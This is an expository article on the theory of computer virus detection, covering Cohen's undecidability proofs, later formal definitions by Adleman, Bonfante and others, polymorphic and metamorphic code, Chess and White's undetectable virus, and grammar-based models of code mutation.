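Rice's theorem does not make the two proofs unnecessary, though Evans cites it as the general result. The theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, and whether a program copies its own text is not such a property, even if we count every changed file as part of the program's output.

Let p be a program that adds the text of p to the front of any file it receives. Let q be a different program that also adds the text of p to the front of any file it receives. The two programs produce the same output for every input. But if a virus has to reproduce its own text exactly, p is a virus and q is not, because q copies p rather than itself.

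The usual proof of Rice's theorem fails for the same reason. It builds a program R that runs some program N and then does whatever *Good*, a program with the property, does. If *Good* copies its own text, R will write out *Good*'s text instead of R's, so R does not copy itself even when N stops. The proof from the halting problem avoids this by using an infection routine that copies the whole program containing it.

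Cohen's definition allows evolved copies, which changes the example. If p counts as an evolved copy of q, then q is also a virus, because it infects files with p, and p can infect further files. If there is no limit on how much a copy may differ, any program with the same output as a virus is also a virus. Rice's theorem would then apply if only the final output mattered, but van Zelst's machines A and B show that other things matter too in Cohen's formal model.

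### Are two forms of a virus equivalent?

Cohen also argued that no algorithm can decide whether two evolved forms of a virus are equivalent, meaning that they do the same thing. Suppose that an algorithm E takes two programs and answers yes exactly when they are equivalent. Cohen describes a virus that produces two kinds of offspring, P₁ and P₂, which are identical except for one line:

| Program | The line that differs |
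|---|---|
| P₁ | if E(P₁, P₂) = yes, print 1 |
| P₂ | if E(P₁, P₂) = yes, print 0 |

If E answers yes, one program prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they are not equivalent and E is wrong. If E answers no, neither prints anything, and the rest of their code is the same, so they are equivalent and E is wrong again.

Whether two programs are equivalent was already known to be undecidable in general. Cohen's argument is sound, but it shows only that the question remains undecidable when both programs are viruses and come from the same parent.

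3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post by Juan Tapiador, describes the result as showing that it is undecidable whether two programs are evolutions of the same virus. That is a different question from whether they are equivalent, and in Cohen's example the answer is yes whatever E returns, because one virus produces both P₁ and P₂. Cohen's 1984 text notes that the two have the same viral effects and may differ slightly in their side effects, in this case a printed digit. For assigning a new sample to a known virus family, common ancestry is likely to matter more than exact equivalence.

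Whether a program is descended from a given virus is also undecidable, but the proof is different. A virus can be written to run a harmless program N and then infect other programs with a new form, Q. Q is a descendant of that virus exactly when N stops, so an algorithm that could always identify descendants would solve the halting problem.

### Does it help to watch what a program does?

Cohen also claimed that detecting viruses by their behaviour is undecidable, because it requires detecting them by their appearance, which he had already shown to be undecidable. His example was the compiler, which he considered a virus that infects only when it receives certain inputs. To tell whether a particular run will cause an infection, one has to recognise those inputs by their appearance.

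This is convincing if the detector must return its answer before the program runs on the real system. Such a detector could first run the program in isolation. Cohen's first proof covers this kind of detector too, although 3OHA takes it to cover only detectors that do not run the program. A detector that always returns an answer after a test run is still an algorithm that takes a program's text and returns yes or no. If it runs `contradictory-virus` in isolation, that program calls the detector, which starts another test run, and so on. To return an answer, the detector has to stop this sequence at some point, and whatever answer it then returns for `contradictory-virus` is wrong.

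A *run-time monitor*, which watches a program as it runs and stops it before a forbidden action, has an easier task because it doesn't have to predict whether the program will infect anything. If `contradictory-virus` tries to write a copy of itself into another program, the monitor can block the attempt. Cohen's argument does not rule this out, because the monitor gives no advance verdict for the program to contradict. However, the monitor must be able to recognise an infection as it happens. This is straightforward for exact copies, because the monitor can compare the program's text with the text that the program is about to write.

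Evolved copies are harder to recognise. Inserting unfamiliar code into another program is an infection only if that code could go on to infect other programs. The monitor would need a perfect detector to decide this correctly in every case before allowing the change, so Cohen's argument does apply here. The monitor can avoid the problem by forbidding something broader that is easy to recognise, such as any change to an existing program. This would block every infection in Cohen's sense, but also many software updates and much of the ordinary work of compilers.

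This distinction helps explain why researchers disagree about behavioural detection. Evans sees no theoretical reason why it could not be perfect, and thinks the real difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely without also forbidding useful behaviour. Thimbleby and colleagues write that detectors which try to catch viruses by their actions "cannot work in general", although they accept that intercepting certain operations gives some protection. Evans is right about actions that a monitor can recognise when they occur, but Thimbleby and colleagues are right if the monitor must tell harmful changes from legitimate ones by what the changed programs will eventually do.

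Bergstra and Ponse conclude that Cohen's result is about forecasting. In their model, a hazard is any call to one particular high-risk device. They propose a test that tries out a behaviour provisionally and approves it if it finishes or calls an external system before reaching a hazard. If the behaviour reaches a hazard first, the test undoes the trial and the program does something else. Behaviours that loop forever without reaching a hazard count as safe.

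Bergstra and Ponse prove that such a test is possible for every behaviour with finitely many states, because the test can check them all. The question remains decidable if the program also has a stack, a memory in which only the most recently stored item is accessible. It becomes undecidable if the program has a Turing machine's tape, because a trial run may continue through new configurations forever. A monitor that only has to block the hazardous call when the program makes it does not face this limit. But it can't certify that a program is harmless, because a program that has not yet infected anything may still do so later.

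### For every detector, some program

Cohen's theorem states that for every detector there is some program that it misjudges. If V(p) is the correct answer about program p, then

$$\forall D\ \exists p:\ D(p) \neq V(p).$$

Each detector D has its own contradictory virus, C_D, which a different detector may judge correctly. No single program makes every detector wrong, because a detector that always answers yes and one that always answers no can't both be wrong about the same program.

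3OHA summarises the theorem as saying that every detection algorithm fails to detect some virus. This is slightly too strong, because a detector that always answers yes misses no viruses. The theorem guarantees an error, but the kind of error depends on the detector:

| Detector D | Answer about C_D | What C_D does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | yes | infects nothing | false positive |
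| Always answers no | no | infects | false negative |
| Answers yes only if the text exactly matches one on a stored list of viruses | no | infects | false negative |
| Answers no only if the program contains no instruction that could change a file | yes | infects nothing | false positive |

The last two detectors show that a detector that makes only one kind of error can still be useful. The list-based detector never flags a harmless program if its list is accurate. The detector that looks for file-changing instructions never misses a virus, although it flags many harmless programs.

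A detector that sometimes answers "don't know" to avoid false positives and false negatives must give that answer for its own contradictory virus, because yes and no would both be wrong. Bergstra and Ponse add a third answer to their version of Cohen's test, and the test then returns that answer for Cohen's construction.

The theorem also allows a detector to be right about every program on any given finite list, because it could store the correct answer for each one. Finding those answers might be difficult, as the Goldbach example shows, but a detector that stores them exists. Cohen made a similar point about individual viruses. His sample virus began with the line 1234567, and he described a replacement for the "run" command that would not start any program beginning with that line.

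Adding C_D to a detector's list doesn't make the detector perfect. The new detector, D′, classifies C_D correctly because C_D calls D, not D′. But D′ has its own contradictory virus. That virus contains the code of D′, including the full text of every program on the list, so it is longer than any of them and can't already be on the list.

Cohen's 1984 text compares viruses and detectors to the horses and riders in a cowboy saying, that every horse can be ridden by somebody and every rider can be thrown by some horse. He meant that for any virus, there is a detector that can catch it, and for any detector, there is a virus that can get past it. The first claim is certainly true of a virus whose text is fixed, but a virus that rewrites itself may have infinitely many forms, too many for any finite list to include.

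## How do other formal definitions change the answer?

Cohen's contradiction requires only a program that can run the detector and act on its answer, so it still works under most definitions of a virus. The definition does affect how hard detection is. According to *Viruses in Turing's Garden*, the security community accepts Cohen's sentence about programs that infect other programs as the basic definition. Several authors have tried to formalise this without the tapes and viral sets that van Zelst criticised. Recognising a virus is harder than the halting problem under one of their definitions, but can be trivial under another because every program counts as a virus.

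### Adleman's infecting functions

In *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988), Adleman defines a virus as a function rather than a program. The function A takes the text of any program p and returns the text of its infected form, A(p). It must be computable and return an output for every program.

In this model a computer holds a fixed number of programs, r₁ to rₙ, and some data, d. Running a program changes these contents. For any given contents, the infected programs must all behave in one of the following ways, as Bonfante and colleagues restate the definition:

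- *Injure.* Every infected program produces the same result, whatever its host was.
- *Infect.* A(p) does what p would have done, then replaces some of the resulting programs with their infected forms. It leaves the resulting data alone.
- *Imitate.* A(p) does exactly what p would have done.

Suppose the data include today's date. On 1 April, every infected program does injury by replacing all files with blank ones. On Mondays other than 1 April, it runs its host and then infects the first program on the machine. On all other days, it only runs its host. An infected program must compute A to infect anything, so the description of A refers to A itself. The recursion theorem shows that such a function exists, and *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) notes that Adleman used the theorem to construct a virus.

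"Injure" is a technical term here. An infected program that ignores its host and prints a birthday greeting also injures, because the definition does not depend on what the user wants.

Adleman sorts viruses into four types using two properties of infected programs. An infected program is *contagious* if, for some input, its result differs from its host's only because it has infected one or more programs. It is *pathogenic* if, for some input, its result differs from its host's in a way that infection does not explain. One of the types, "Epeian", is named after Epeius, who built the Trojan horse.

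| Type | Any infected program pathogenic? | Any infected program contagious? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | no | no | A adds a comment line to each program |
| Epeian | yes | no | A adds only the 1 April behaviour |
| Disseminating | no | yes | A adds only the Monday behaviour |
| Malicious | yes | yes | A adds both |

The benign and Epeian examples copy nothing, so they are not viruses in Cohen's sense. Under Adleman's definition, even the function that returns every program unchanged is a benign virus, because its "infected" programs always imitate their hosts. Van Zelst considers Adleman's theory the most convincing he has seen, but objects that a program that is neither pathogenic nor contagious can hardly be called infected. He also points out that people encounter viruses as infected programs and never see the function A.

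### A question harder than halting

Adleman proved that the set of viruses, in his sense, is *Π₂-complete*. The term describes the logical form of a question.

A question is semi-decidable if it has the form "does there exist a y such that…?" and an algorithm can check the condition for any given y. The standard example, given by Mayr (2025) in the Edinburgh lecture course *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, is whether a machine accepts an input. The machine accepts if there exists a y such that it accepts within y steps, and an algorithm can check this by running the machine for y steps.

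A Π₂ question has the form "for every y, is there a z such that…?", where an algorithm can again check the condition after "such that". Whether a program stops on *every* input is such a question: for every input y, is there a number z such that the program stops within z steps? A Π₂ question is *complete* if an algorithm can translate every other Π₂ question into it, which makes it as hard as any question of this form.

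A Π₂-complete question is undecidable even with a perfect halting tester. One such question is whether a program halts on every input. Applying the tester to each input in turn would eventually find any input on which the program runs forever, but if there is none, the checking would never end.

Recognising viruses in Adleman's sense is at least as hard as recognising programs that stop on every input. To see why, take any such virus W and any program N. Define a new procedure that, given a program p, first runs N on the text of p, discards the result, and then returns W(p). If N stops on every input, the new procedure computes the same function as W, so it is a virus. If N runs forever on some p, the procedure never returns an infected form of p, so it is not a virus.

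This argument concerns the procedure that does the infecting, whereas a scanner receives a file that may be infected. Van Zelst warns that Adleman's theorem does not show whether an algorithm can decide if a given program is contagious or pathogenic, and he describes the undecidability of that question as unproven. For contagion, it can be proved with the reduction from the halting problem that works for Cohen's viruses, because in Adleman's model an infected program does its host's work before it infects anything. If the disseminating virus from the table infects a host that only runs some program N and discards the result, the infected host is contagious if and only if N stops. Adleman also proved that, for some individual viruses, no algorithm can always recognise the infected forms, which is possible only when the number of forms is unlimited.

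### Viruses as programs again

Bonfante and colleagues define a virus as a program v, considered together with a *propagation function* B. This function takes the texts of v and a host p and returns the infected program B(v, p). The program v is a virus with respect to B if, for every p and x,

$$\varphi_v(p, x) = \varphi_{B(v,p)}(x).$$

The left side is the result of running the virus on the host p and the rest of the system, x. The right side is the result of running the infected program on x. The two runs must give the same result, or both must go on forever.

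The recursion theorem guarantees that every computable B has at least one virus. Since B is computable, some program q takes y, p and x, works out the text B(y, p), and runs it on x. The theorem then provides a program v that does what q does when y is v's own text:

$$\varphi_v(p, x) = \varphi_q(v, p, x) = \varphi_{B(v,p)}(x).$$

Bonfante and colleagues see this as an advantage over definitions that list conditions without showing that any program meets them. But the proof works for every computable B, including functions that have nothing to do with infection. For example, let B(v, p) = p, so the "infected" program is just the host. A virus with respect to this B is any program that takes p and x and runs p on x, which is an ordinary interpreter. Bonfante and colleagues acknowledge that their definition includes programs that hardly anyone would call viruses.

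In practice they start from the behaviour they want and construct B from it. For example, they describe an overwriting virus by the function that replaces every file with the text v. The recursion theorem turns this description into a program, and B(v, p) is a program for the same function with v and p already filled in.

### What Adleman's definition leaves out

Every virus in Adleman's sense has a counterpart in this model. The counterpart takes a host p, computes A(p) and runs it. The converse is false, partly because Adleman's computer holds a fixed number of programs. An *organism*, in the terminology of Bonfante and colleagues, leaves its host alone and puts a copy of itself beside it:

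$$\varphi_v(p) = (v, p).$$

A program that creates a separate copy of itself each time it runs can fill the computer's memory if it runs repeatedly. Adleman's definition does not account for the extra program. He recognised this problem and suggested studying "computer organisms" in general, with viruses as a special case. Adleman (2017) later used the word "Turene" for any self-reproducing item stored in a computer. This broader approach suits worms, which need no host.

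In Adleman's definition, infection also leaves data unchanged, apart from any changes the host makes. His "infect" clause therefore doesn't cover a virus that spreads by altering documents, though the newer definition does.

Removing both differences still does not make the definitions equivalent. Bonfante and colleagues describe a "wagger virus", whose infected programs do their normal work and then swap the computer's two other programs, r₁ and r₂. Suppose that some function A of Adleman's kind produced these infected programs. The infected forms of a host that does nothing and a host that adds 1 to the data give different results, so A does not injure. If r₁ and r₂ differ, the infected form of the host that does nothing changes the computer's contents, so A does not imitate. A must therefore infect, which requires the first program after the run to be either r₁ or A(r₁). But that program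 is r₂, which we can choose to be neither, so no such A exists.

The proof is correct, but the wagger virus never copies itself. This example shows that the newer definition covers programs that Adleman's does not, including some that Cohen would not have counted as viruses.

### When detection becomes easy

For a given B, the detection problem is to recognise the set of programs that are viruses with respect to B. Bonfante and colleagues prove that the difficulty of this problem depends on B.

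For some choices of B, the problem is Π₂-complete. The proof uses a B that ignores v. The infected form of p returns t(p, x) on input x, where t is a fixed function that always gives an answer. A program v is then a virus exactly when it computes t, and recognising the programs that compute a given function of this kind is known to be Π₂-complete.

This example is odd because B copies nothing, so the infected program contains no trace of the virus. But the Π₂ result also holds for the overwriting virus, which does copy itself. For any program N, we can write a program that first runs N on its whole input, discards the result, and then replaces every file with its own text. This program meets the definition of an overwriting virus if and only if N stops on every input.

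For other choices of B, an algorithm can recognise every virus. Bonfante and colleagues call this one of the very few positive results about detection. Their first example uses the routine S from the proof of the recursion theorem, which fills in a program's first input in advance. In effect, they let B(v, p) = S(v, p). The rule for S states that

$$\varphi_{S(v,p)}(x) = \varphi_v(p, x),$$

which is exactly the condition for v to be a virus, and it holds for every program v. For example, let v be a program that adds two numbers. Since programs and data are interchangeable in this model, its host can be the number 3. The "infected form" of 3 is then a program that adds 3 to its input. Running v on 3 and 5 gives 8, and so does running the infected form on 5. The addition program is therefore a virus with respect to this B, and so is every other program.

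A detector that always answers yes is never wrong here. The question is decidable only because it no longer distinguishes viruses from anything else, so the result doesn't help detect programs that copy themselves.

A further theorem gives decidable sets of viruses that do not include every program. Let C be any decidable set that contains all the programs that never stop on any input. For instance, C could be all programs except those whose only instruction is to print a fixed text and stop. Let B first check whether v is in C. If it is, B returns S(v, p), and v is a virus as before. If it isn't, B returns a program that does the same as S(v, p) but adds 1 to the result. Any program outside C stops on some input, and there the two sides of the definition differ by 1, so the program is not a virus. The viruses with respect to B are therefore exactly the members of C.

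An algorithm can recognise these viruses because B was built around a set that an algorithm could already recognise. The theorem shows how much freedom the definition leaves in choosing B. A positive result would be informative about real viruses only if B described a real method of infection.

### The virus and the infected file

Gladychev (2020), in *Computer Viruses: The Abstract Theory Revisited*, objects that B(v, p) is not the infected form of p. The definition of Bonfante and colleagues requires that running the infected program have the same result as running the virus by itself on the same files. This fails for a virus that attaches itself to the end of each program if one of its hosts deletes every file. When the infected host runs, the host's part runs first and leaves the virus nothing to infect, but the virus run by itself infects all the files.

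The objection is sound. In their construction, B(v, p) is a program for the virus's behaviour with v and p filled in, while the file that such a virus leaves on the disk is p with v attached. The two can behave differently, so the detection theorems, though valid, do not describe a scanner that examines files on a disk.

Gladychev therefore specifies separately how the virus changes the system, what an infected file contains, and what that file does when it runs. A search function selects the targets, and a further condition determines when infection takes place. He leaves out injury to concentrate on copying. This allows him to define several classes that earlier models described poorly or not at all:

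- A *document virus* infects files that a particular interpreter, such as a word processor, can execute. The interpreter is part of the definition and must be present on the computer.
- A *source code virus* infects the text that programmers write, and takes effect after a compiler has translated it.
- A *duplicator virus* creates a new file that contains only itself, much like an organism.
- A *companion virus* keeps an unmodified copy of the host in one file and puts the virus in another, with a pointer to the host, such as its file path.

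Earlier formulas for companion viruses were flawed because a single file containing both programs could satisfy them. Gladychev excludes this case by requiring that nobody can reconstruct the host from the pointer alone. His framework describes infection more accurately, but he proves no new theorem about detection.

### Harm and permission

Thimbleby and colleagues make unwanted behaviour part of the definition by defining a virus as a Trojan horse that also infects other programs. They compare two states of a computer, one clean and one infected. A program with the same name in both states must look the same at first, but for most sequences of commands a difference must eventually appear. Running the program must also infect some named program. They leave the exact meaning of "most" to future research.

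In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether a program is a virus without something to compare it with. Comparison alone does not show which version is the impostor, so somebody has to specify which state is clean. As they remark, a hacker could jokingly call the real login program a Trojan version of the fake one.

Given a clean state and a particular method of infection, it is semi-decidable whether another state is infected, because the definition admits only methods whose pairs of clean and infected states an algorithm can list. This does not provide a way to find an unknown method, and Thimbleby and colleagues say that no finite number of examples is enough to infer one.

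None of these definitions accounts for whether a program's actions are permitted. Thimbleby and colleagues note that a programmer who replaces system files while developing a compiler is hard to distinguish from an attacker on technical grounds. *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* attributes the dispute over beneficial viruses mainly to the two sides using different definitions.

| Definition | What is copied | Into what | Do harm or permission matter? | Difficulty of detection |
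|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, in words | the program, possibly evolved | other programs | no | undecidable; semi-decidable for exact copies |
| Adleman | the infection, through the function A; in some types nothing | a fixed number of programs | injury defines some types, but is not required | Π₂-complete |
| Bonfante and colleagues | whatever B specifies, possibly nothing | programs or data, existing or new | no | depends on B, from trivial to Π₂-complete |
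| Thimbleby and colleagues | the ability to infect and to cause a difference | named programs, existing or new | unwanted behaviour does | semi-decidable for a known method and clean state |
| Gladychev | the virus, in a specified infected form | programs, documents, source code or new files | no | no separate theorem |

### "Some input" and "every input"

Much of the variation in the last column comes from the words "some" and "every". To see this, consider only exact copies. Let C(v, x, t) mean that program v, started on input x, has written a copy of its own text into another program within t steps. An algorithm can check this by running v for t steps in isolation and comparing the texts. The common questions about copying differ only in what they ask about x and t:

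| Question | Form | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Did v copy itself in this finished run? | C(v, x, t), with x and t known | decide it |
| Does v copy itself on some input? | ∃x ∃t C(v, x, t) | confirm every yes, but not every no |
| Does v never copy itself? | ∀x ∀t not C(v, x, t) | confirm every no, but not every yes |
| Does v copy itself on every input? | ∀x ∃t C(v, x, t) | in general, confirm neither |

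An algorithm can confirm a yes to the second question by running v on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. The step limits keep it from getting stuck on an input for which v runs forever, so if v ever copies itself, the search will find an example. The third question is the second with yes and no exchanged, so a perfect halting tester would answer both by determining whether the search ends.

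The tester would not settle the fourth question, which is Π₂-complete for the same reason as recognising an overwriting virus.

Cohen wrote that a virus *can* infect other programs, which corresponds to infecting on at least one input. Adleman requires an infecting function to work for every program, and Bonfante and colleagues require their equation to hold for every host and every input. These stricter conditions make recognizing a virus harder than solving the halting problem, but a defender rarely needs to know whether they hold, since a program that copies itself on even one input can spread.

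Allowing copies to evolve adds another "for every" to the definition. If v copies itself exactly, one successful copy shows that the next generation can do the same, but a copy that differs from v might have lost the ability to reproduce. One could require that for every number n, v has some line of descent at least n generations long. An algorithm can check any finite record of such a line, given a rule for what counts as a copy, but the whole requirement has the "for every, there exists" form of a Π₂ question.

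## What changes when a virus rewrites its own code?

If a virus always copies itself exactly, a scanner can find it by searching for part of its text. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how antivirus researchers chose a sequence of instructions, called a *signature*, that appeared in every copy of a virus and was unique to it. Scanners then searched each file for known signatures. Virus writers responded with viruses whose copies differed from one another.

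### Fixed, polymorphic and metamorphic code

The first step was encryption. An encrypted virus stores its main part, or body, in scrambled form, together with a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Each copy uses a different key, so the scrambled body looks different too. The unscrambling routine stays the same, so scanners could use it as a signature. But because the routine is short, its signature is more likely to occur by chance in a harmless program, and false positives became more common.

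*Polymorphic* code changes the unscrambling routine as well. Nachenberg reports that some viruses could generate "billions of billions of billions" of different routines, far too many to list. All of them restore the same body, so scanners of the mid-1990s ran each suspect program in a simulated computer and searched the simulated memory for the body's signature. This method cut the time researchers needed to add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner from days or months to minutes or hours.

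The scanner still has to decide when to stop the simulation. Nachenberg estimates that simulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. He compares the decision to the halting problem. Selçuk and colleagues cite a proof that supports this comparison. It shows, by reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will unpack and run hidden code.

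*Metamorphic* code rewrites itself completely each time it copies itself but keeps the same function, so simulating it does not reveal a constant body. In *Hunting for Metamorphic*, a 2003 Symantec white paper, Ször and Ferrie wrote that most people found polymorphic viruses "boring" because most scanners could deal with them, and that metamorphic viruses were the next challenge for most products.

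| Kind of virus | What differs between copies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | nothing | the whole text |
| Encrypted | the scrambled body | the unscrambling routine and the hidden body |
| Polymorphic | the scrambled body and the unscrambling routine | the hidden body |
| Metamorphic | the whole text | the function |

Mathematical papers often use "polymorphic" for any virus with more than one form.

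### How a virus can have infinitely many forms

A program can contain a rule for producing its next form, though it can't store infinitely many forms of itself. Bonfante and colleagues prove this with a *padding function*, which changes a program's text without changing what it computes, for example by adding a numbered comment. For every number i, Pad(q, i) computes the same function as program q, and different values of i give different texts.

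Let q be a program that says what form number i should do, given i and the text of a generator. The recursion theorem provides a generator r that can use its own text:

$$\varphi_r(i) = \text{Pad}(S(q, r, i),\ i).$$

Here S builds both r and i into q to produce a program, Gen(i). If q runs the generator on i + 1, then Gen(0) outputs Gen(1), Gen(1) outputs Gen(2), and so on without repetition.

A virus with infinitely many forms can still be detectable. Suppose the padding makes each form longer than the one before. An algorithm can then decide whether a text of 5,000 characters is one of the forms by generating Gen(0), Gen(1) and so on, comparing each with the text, and stopping when a form is longer than 5,000 characters.

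Recognising every virus that has infinitely many forms is much harder. Filiol (2007), in *Metamorphism, Formal Grammars and Undecidable Code Mutation*, cites a proof by Zuo and Zhou that this problem is *Σ₃-complete*. A Σ₃ question has the form "is there an x such that for every y there is a z such that…?" Here, x roughly corresponds to the routines that control infection and damage, y to the contents of a computer, and z to a number of steps. Even a method that correctly answered every Π₂ question, such as whether a program stops on every input, could not answer every Σ₃ question.

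### One virus that no algorithm can detect

Cohen's sample virus had a recognisable first line, and in 1987 he concluded that, for individual viruses, "no infection can exist that cannot be detected". David Chess and Steve White published a counterexample in 2000, in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*.

Their theorem is about a family of programs. As 3OHA explains the definition, a program p eventually produces q if p outputs q, or outputs a program that outputs q, and so on through any number of steps. Every program in a family eventually produces itself and every other member, and the family includes every program that both eventually produces its members and is eventually produced by them. Chess and White call a family a "viral set", but Cohen uses the term differently. Two unrelated viruses that copy themselves exactly can form one viral set in Cohen's sense, but they belong to different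 families. The definition also excludes some evolving viruses, such as Gen(0), which belongs to no family because none of its descendants produces it again.

Chess and White's virus, W, has a main part that never changes and a test, t, that does:

```
form of W with test t:
    if t(own text) = yes:
        stop
    else:
        output this program with t replaced by a random program
```

The simplest test ignores its input and always answers no. The program with this test outputs a copy of itself with a randomly chosen test. Since any program text might be chosen, it can produce every program of this shape, including itself. The same is true of any program of this shape whose test answers no about the program's own text. If the test answers yes or never answers, the program outputs nothing. W therefore consists of exactly those programs of this shape whose tests answer no about them. Most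 random texts would not work as tests, so most of the copies would output nothing, but the proof requires only that each program in W can produce the others.

Suppose an algorithm C always determines correctly whether a program is a form of W. Let w be the program of this shape that uses C as its test.

- If C answers yes about w, then w stops without producing anything. It is not a form of W, so the answer is a false positive.
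- If C answers no about w, then w produces new programs and is a form of W, so the answer is a false negative.

Therefore, no algorithm can recognise W without error. This is true even if its designer has a sample of W and understands it completely, because the proof does not assume that anything about W is secret.

Cohen's theorem and this one differ in logical form. Let V(p) be the correct answer to whether p is a virus, and W(p) the correct answer to whether p is a form of W:

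$$\text{Cohen:}\quad \forall D\ \exists p:\ D(p) \neq V(p)$$

$$\text{Chess and White:}\quad \exists W\ \forall D\ \exists p:\ D(p) \neq W(p)$$

Cohen's contradictory virus is built to defeat a particular detector, whereas Chess and White's single virus causes every detector to make an error. Different detectors may misjudge different forms of that virus, and a detector can recognize any single form by keeping it on a list. "Undetectable" therefore describes all the virus's forms taken together rather than any one infected file.

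### A looser notion of detection

Like Adleman's earlier result about individual viruses, this proof may not rule out a detector that is allowed to confuse one virus with another. Such a detector might find every form of W, and a defender who wants to keep infected files off a computer may not care which virus a file contains.

Chess and White rule this out too. As Selçuk and colleagues summarise it, under their looser notion a detector for a given virus must answer yes about every program infected with that virus and no about every program not infected with any virus. It may answer either way about a program infected with some other virus. The proof still works because, if C answers yes about w, then w produces nothing and never infects anything, so even the looser notion requires C to answer no.

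W is a counterexample to Cohen's remark if by "infection" he meant a virus with all its forms, and if he meant detection without false positives or false negatives. If he meant a single infected file, the remark is true, because a detector can store the text of that file. His sample virus had the same first line in every copy, so it doesn't show which he meant.

The theorem gives virus writers little practical help. A scanner can find every form of W by searching for its main part, which never changes, and flagging any program that contains it, whatever the test is. The only false positives will be programs that contain all of W's copying code but never use it, or that contain the same text as data. Few users would miss such programs. If a scanner is allowed to leave some cases undecided, it can also avoid false positives by running the test in isolation and flagging the program only if the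 test returns no. This will eventually confirm every form of W, so the question is semi-decidable.

### Viruses that no decidable set can isolate

Bonfante and colleagues also looked for a detector that does not have to recognise the infected forms exactly. Let I be the set of infected forms of a virus, and let G be the set of all programs that behave like one of them, whether or not the virus produced them. They call the virus *isolable* if there is a decidable set R such that

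$$I \subseteq R \subseteq G.$$

If an attacker uses only programs from I, a user can safely refuse to run anything in R. This stops every infected form and blocks only programs that behave like infected ones. The detector may give either answer for programs that are in G but not in I.

Some viruses are not isolable. In an example from Bonfante and colleagues, I is the set K of all programs that stop when given their own text as input. K is semi-decidable but not decidable. Suppose that some decidable set R contains K and is contained in G. Then one can write a program r that stops on every input outside R and runs forever on every input in R. The next step is to determine whether r stops on its own text.

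1. If it does, r belongs to K by definition, and therefore to R. But r stops only on texts outside R, which is a contradiction.
2. If it does not, r belongs to R, and therefore to G, so it behaves like some program k in K. Since k stops on the text of k, so does r. That means k is outside R, although R contains all of K. This is a contradiction too.

The proof is correct, but this "virus" is as strange as some of the paper's earlier examples. Its propagation function replaces each host with some program from K and copies nothing.

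Chess and White's virus is a more convincing example, and their argument covers it with a small change. Suppose a decidable set R isolates W, and let C be the algorithm that decides R. Consider again the program w that uses C as its test. If C returns yes, w is in R but produces nothing, so it does not behave like any form of W. If C returns no, w is a form of W outside R. R therefore either includes a program that behaves differently from the virus or omits a form of it, so R does not isolate W.

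### Variants as strings

Filiol models self-rewriting code as a system for rewriting strings. Each instruction is a letter, a program is a string of letters, and a rule permits one piece of a string to be replaced by another. The variants of a virus are the strings that the rules can produce from a starting string.

For example, take the letters a, x and y, the starting string xy, and two rules:

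- replace x with ax
- replace y with ay

One series of steps is

$$xy \Rightarrow axy \Rightarrow axay \Rightarrow aaxay.$$

The rules produce infinitely many variants, but each has any number of a's followed by an x, then any number of a's and a y. An algorithm can check a string by reading it once from left to right. It accepts aaxay and rejects ayax, because the y comes before the x. The letters have no meaning, and the example shows only that a simple test can recognise an infinite set of variants.

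Deciding whether one string is a variant of another means deciding whether the rules can turn one into the other. This is the *word problem*, and Emil Post proved in 1947 that no algorithm can solve it for every set of rules.

The difficulty comes from rules that can shorten a string. If no rule does, as in the example, every string on the way to aaxay has at most five letters. There are only 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 non-empty strings of that length or less, so an algorithm can find all those reachable from xy through such strings. If aaxay is not among them, it is not a variant. If rules can shorten strings, the only route to a five-letter string may pass through strings of a million letters, and no algorithm can always work out when to stop searching. The question is still semi-decidable, because a search will eventually find a route if one exists.

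### Why the word problem is undecidable

Rewriting rules can imitate a Turing machine. Recall machine A, which moves right over 0s and 1s until it reaches a blank, writes a 1 there and stops. Let the letter s mark the position of the head while the machine is running, let h mark it after the machine has stopped, and let ] mark the end of the used tape. Three rules then describe the machine:

- replace s0 with 0s
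- replace s1 with 1s
- replace s] with h1]

Some further rules let h absorb any symbol next to it. If the tape holds a single 0, the rules give

$$s0] \Rightarrow 0s] \Rightarrow 0h1] \Rightarrow h1] \Rightarrow h] \Rightarrow h.$$

The string shrinks to h exactly when the machine stops. Machine A always stops, but the same construction works for any Turing machine. An algorithm for the word problem would therefore solve the halting problem.

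A defender who has a sample of a virus knows the starting string, so only the suspect string varies. The problem can still be undecidable. If we reverse all the rules, we can start from h and work backwards to the strings from which the machine would have stopped. For a universal machine, no algorithm can decide which strings these are. So for at least one fixed set of rules and one fixed starting string, no algorithm can always recognise the variants.

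### Which rules make detection possible?

A *grammar* is a set of rewriting rules with two kinds of symbol. Auxiliary symbols are placeholders that must all disappear before a string is finished, and the rest are the letters of the finished string. Linguists and computer scientists follow Noam Chomsky in sorting grammars into four classes. The *membership problem* for a grammar is to decide whether it can produce a given finished string.

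| Class of grammar | What its rules may do | Membership problem |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (3) | replace a placeholder with letters and at most one new placeholder, always at the same end | decidable in polynomial time |
| Context-free (2) | replace a single placeholder, whatever stands next to it | decidable in polynomial time |
| Context-sensitive (1) | replace longer pieces, but never shorten the string | decidable, but PSPACE-complete |
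| Unrestricted (0) | replace any piece that contains a placeholder | undecidable, but semi-decidable |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known algorithms for such problems can take an extremely long time.

The table follows the classification in Augusto's *Metamorphism* (2026). Filiol instead assigns "NP-complexity" to both classes 1 and 2, and warns that virus writers could make detection impractical by using either. Augusto's classification is the standard one, so Filiol's warning does not hold for class 2, the context-free languages. Compilers routinely check membership in these languages.

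Filiol found in 2007 that nearly all known polymorphic viruses corresponded to regular grammars, which explains why scanners could detect them. Even the most sophisticated metamorphic virus he had analysed belonged to what he called trivial classes. As far as he knew, virus writers had neglected the hard classes, which remained a theoretical possibility.

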